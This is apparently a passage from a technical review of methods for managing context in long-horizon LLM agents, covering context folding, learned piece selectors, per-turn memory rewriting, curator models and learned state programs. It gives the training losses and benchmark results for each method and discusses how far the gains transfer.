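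SUPO summarises when the context is full, which may be halfway through a search. In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) let the agent choose which steps to condense, using two extra tools. `branch` starts a subtask with its own instructions, and `return` ends it with a message about the outcome. The harness then removes the steps in between, so the main thread keeps only the instructions and that message from the subtask. The text before the branch stays unchanged, so the server can still use its cache.

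Sun and colleagues found that the final reward alone was not enough to teach this. With plain GRPO, the agent did too much work in the main thread and often failed to return after finishing a subtask. They therefore added a penalty Q for individual tokens:

A = (clip(R + Q, 0, 1) − mean) / standard deviation,

where "clip" keeps the value between 0 and 1. Q is −1 for tokens in the main thread once it fills more than half the window, except in turns that open a branch. It is also −1 for failed tool calls, and −0.2 for every token of a branch that strays from its subtask, as judged by GPT-5-nano. Because of the clipping, Q has no effect in a failed run, where R is already 0. In a successful run, a penalty of −1 makes the token count as if the run had failed. This partly addresses the credit problem by singling out poor choices within successful runs.

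On BrowseComp-Plus, plain GRPO lengthened the main thread from about 12,200 tokens to 22,300, and the penalties shortened it to 7,800. With plain GRPO, 74% of runs finished within the limit, compared with 94% with the penalties.

All the agents in the next table use the same open model, Seed-OSS-36B. The last two could use up to ten windows of 32,000 tokens.

| Before → after training | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
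|---|---|---|
| Full history, 32,000 tokens | 28.6% → 44.6% | 43.6% → 48.0% |
| Full history, 327,000 tokens | 47.8% → 54.0% | 55.2% → 57.4% |
| Summaries | 38.6% → 52.7% | 48.8% → 55.0% |
| Folding | 42.0% → 62.0% | 49.2% → 58.0% |

Before training, keeping the full history in a large window worked best on both benchmarks. After training, folding led by 12 of 150 questions on BrowseComp-Plus, but by only 3 of 500 bugs on SWE-bench Verified.

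SUPO's coding result also looks less impressive in the table, where the full history scored 57.4% with a large enough window. The trained summary agent scored 55.0% with an average of 74.9 tool calls. Both figures match SUPO's on the poster, so these are probably the same runs. Training therefore removed most of the disadvantage of summaries on these two benchmarks, but did not make them better than the full history.

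### CarryOn: learning which pieces to carry

CarryOn leaves the agent's model unchanged and trains a separate selector with 0.6 billion parameters. Li, Yang and colleagues split old tool outputs into small pieces, such as single contact records. At each step, the selector reads the task, the latest output and one old piece at a time, and scores the piece for its general relevance and the probability that the next action will use it. The harness fills 16,384 characters with the latest interaction and the most relevant pieces, then adds any other piece whose probability of use is at least 50%. Pieces that are left out stay in storage and can return later. The agent also keeps a note of up to 128 tokens on what it has done and what comes next.

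Unlike SUPO and Context-Folding, CarryOn doesn't learn from rewards. It works backwards from successful runs. In the earlier example, the agent looks up its user's coworkers at step 9 and pays them at step 33, so their records are positive examples for the steps in between. Claude Sonnet 5 also annotated which evidence the agent relied on. For a useful piece with relevance r⁺ and an apparently unused one with r⁻, training minimises

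ln(1 + exp(0.2 + r⁻ − r⁺)),

which falls as the useful piece moves ahead. These labels connect a late action directly to the early output behind it, so they largely avoid the credit problem. But they come only from successes, so the selector never sees which omissions make a run fail.

| Full history → CarryOn | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (168 tasks) | 43.5% → 79.8% | 65.5% → 84.5% | 53.6% → 72.0% |
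| OfficeBench (95 tasks) | 63.2% → 69.5% | 66.3% → 66.3% | 51.6% → 66.3% |
| Tau2 Telecom (40 customer-service tasks) | 75.0% → 75.0% | 80.0% → 90.0% | 62.5% → 77.5% |

The average gain is 13.3 points, but the largest, for Claude Sonnet 5 on AppWorld, may be due more to a weak baseline than to CarryOn. With the full history, Claude scored 22 points lower than the small Qwen3.8-27B, which suggests that something in the set-up hurt Claude's performance. The learned selection also contributed little to this gain. When the researchers replaced it with the most recent pieces that fit, Claude still scored 76.2%, only six tasks fewer. Removing the agent's note lowered the score to 66.1%.

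### Compacting at every turn

In *Continuous Context Management*, Hoy, Celik and colleagues (2026) have the agent rewrite its memory with every action. The next prompt contains only the task, that memory and the latest tool output. They first tested this on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, without training the model for it.

| | Success, full history | Success, memory only | Cost per task, full history | Cost per task, memory only |
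|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.7% | 31.5% | $0.47 | $0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.4% | 40.4% | $0.83 | $1.09 |
| GLM-5 | 34.8% | 29.2% | $0.52 | $0.12 |
| Kimi K3 | 62.9% | 64.0% | $0.30 | $0.62 |

Kimi K3 solved one more task with the method than with the full history, while the other three models solved 5 to 16 fewer. The method cut input tokens by 76% to 84% but saved money only for GLM-5, which had no prompt caching.

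In Belcak and colleagues' nearly identical one-action experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 improved by 4.6 points on a newer version of the benchmark. The instructions for writing the memory may explain part of the difference. Hoy and colleagues asked for a compact memory, and the longest had only 1,403 tokens.

They then trained two small models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, with GRPO and a second signal. A frozen copy of the untrained model receives the full history of the run and scores each action token that the trained model wrote from memory. If the copy gives a token probability p_full and the trained model gives it p_mem, the token's weight is

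g = 1 / (1 + exp(−5Δ)), where Δ = ln p_full − ln p_mem.

The total loss is

GRPO loss − 0.01 · mean(g · ln p_mem).

Suppose the agent must enter the port at step 80. The weight is 0.996 if it writes 5433, which has a probability of 20% from memory and 60% with the full history, and 0.004 if it writes 5432, for which these probabilities are reversed. A weight of 0.5 is neutral, because raising every sampled token equally has no effect on average. The scorer therefore gives feedback at the step where the missing fact matters, long before the final result. However, it scores only actions, so the model still learns what to write to memory from the final reward. Without that reward, the 4B model solved none of 128 shopping tasks and the 8B model solved one.

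These tasks come from WebShop. The table shows each trained method's best result during training.

| WebShop tasks solved | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Full history, untrained | 3.9% | 16.4% |
| Memory only, untrained | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Full history, GRPO | 81.3% | 82.8% |
| Memory only, GRPO | 32.8% | 32.8% |
| Memory only, GRPO and scorer | 86.7% | 77.3% |

The 4B model changed its memory on only 13% of turns with GRPO alone, but on every turn with the scorer. Making better use of the memory apparently led the model to keep it up to date.

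The comparison with full history is close. With the scorer, the 4B model solved seven more tasks than its full-history counterpart, and the 8B model solved seven fewer. Hoy and colleagues picked the best checkpoints using the same 128 tasks, which favours methods with unstable results. By the last checkpoint, the 8B model with the scorer had fallen to 57.8%, while its full-history counterpart still scored 80.5%.

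WebShop is a weak test of forgetting because its tasks are short. They last at most 15 turns, and when the trained 4B model kept the full history, the largest prompt in a typical run was about 1,700 tokens. On Endless Terminals, a set of command-line tasks, the 8B model reached 32.0% with the scorer and 35.3% with the full history.

### A separate curator

Customers can't retrain a closed model, but they can train a smaller one to prepare its context. *Escaping the Context Bottleneck* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) trains a curator model with 7 billion parameters to rewrite the memory after each step. A frozen model then acts based on that memory and the latest observation. The curator receives a reward of 1 if the frozen model completes the task.

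On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, Gemini 3.0 Flash improved from 36.4% to 41.2%. The "Full Context" baseline there already replaced old web pages with placeholders, so the gain was over masking. On DeepSearch, where the baseline kept the full history, the score rose from 53.9% to 57.1% and token use fell from 46,700 to 6,600.

With GPT-4o-mini as the acting model, training the curator raised WebArena success from 13.9% to 21.8%. Gemini 3.0 Flash did better as a curator without any such training, reaching 23.6% on WebArena and 42.1% on DeepSearch, where the trained curator reached 34.9%. The small curator's main advantage is therefore its cost.

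### Can a learned state replace the history?

Chittepu and colleagues study compact state abstractions to find what a particular agent needs to remember. They call a state sufficient if the agent succeeds about as often with it as with the full history. The agent doesn't have to take the same actions in both cases, since many tasks have several solutions.

Their state comes from a short Python program φ, which updates it at every step:

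sₜ = φ(sₜ₋₁, oₜ, aₜ₋₁).

The agent, GPT-5.6 Luna, never changes. Another model call proposes programs for managing its context, and the system runs the agent with each. If success falls more than 10% below the full-history level, a model compares the runs to find what the program lost, and the system tries up to three repairs. The search prefers passing programs that use fewer tokens, then combines and changes the best ones. It doesn't need to assign credit to single steps, because it judges each program by its results over whole runs.

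On ALFWorld tasks that involve finding and moving an object, the resulting program records the agent's location, the places it has searched, the target, what it is holding and the current phase of the task. This cut the average input from 281 tokens to 82 and lowered the success rate from 100% to 96%. Across ten kinds of task in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld and three evaluations, the average difference from full history was +1.7 points (95% confidence interval −1.8 to +5.3).

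A learned state can therefore replace the history in many of these simple worlds, but it saved few or no tokens in two kinds of task. For placing two objects, the best program saved only 7% of the tokens, and for experiments with forces, the best program used 5% more tokens than the full history. Both programs kept something close to a list of recent events. The full histories were also short, averaging fewer than 600 tokens per step, and coding or office work would be much harder to describe with a fixed set of fields.

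### How far the gains transfer

The evidence that this training generalizes is much stronger for longer tasks of a familiar kind than for new kinds of task. SUPO gained from extra summaries, and Sun and colleagues' agent, trained with at most ten branches, used 32.6 on average when it had to answer 50 questions in one session. But the BrowseComp-Plus agents were trained on other questions from the same benchmark, CarryOn needs a new selector for each benchmark, and Chittepu and colleagues search for a new program for each kind of task. Training can also damage other abilities. After GRPO on WebShop with memory only, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, fell from 80.1% to 66.7%. With the scorer, it fell only to 74.5%. Full-history training lowered it to 67.9%, about as much as memory-only training did.

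Separate memory models transfer more easily between agents. The same CarryOn selector worked with three acting models, and Li, Lyu and colleagues paired their curator with four. *SUMONE* (2026) trains a 2-billion-parameter summariser without the agent it will serve. Training checks whether the summary contains fabrications and how much of the original content another model can reconstruct from it. A separate agent in OpenCode then uses the finished summariser. Training this way avoids the long wait for a final result, but a summary that lets a model reconstruct much of the text may still omit a detail the agent needs.

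There is less public evidence on larger models. *CompactionRL* (2026), which also trains actions and summaries together, reports gains for models with 30 and 106 billion parameters, and its developers used the method in training the 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.2. In the 106-billion model, summaries grew longer and more detailed when training rewarded them directly, and shorter when it didn't. *ACM* (2026) found that context management makes a measurable difference only once a model can sustain long runs, so results from small models may understate its value. However, Kimi K3 managed without special training, and GPT-5.4 performed well under repeated ordinary compaction. None of these studies compares a leading closed model trained this way with the same model trained on its full history.
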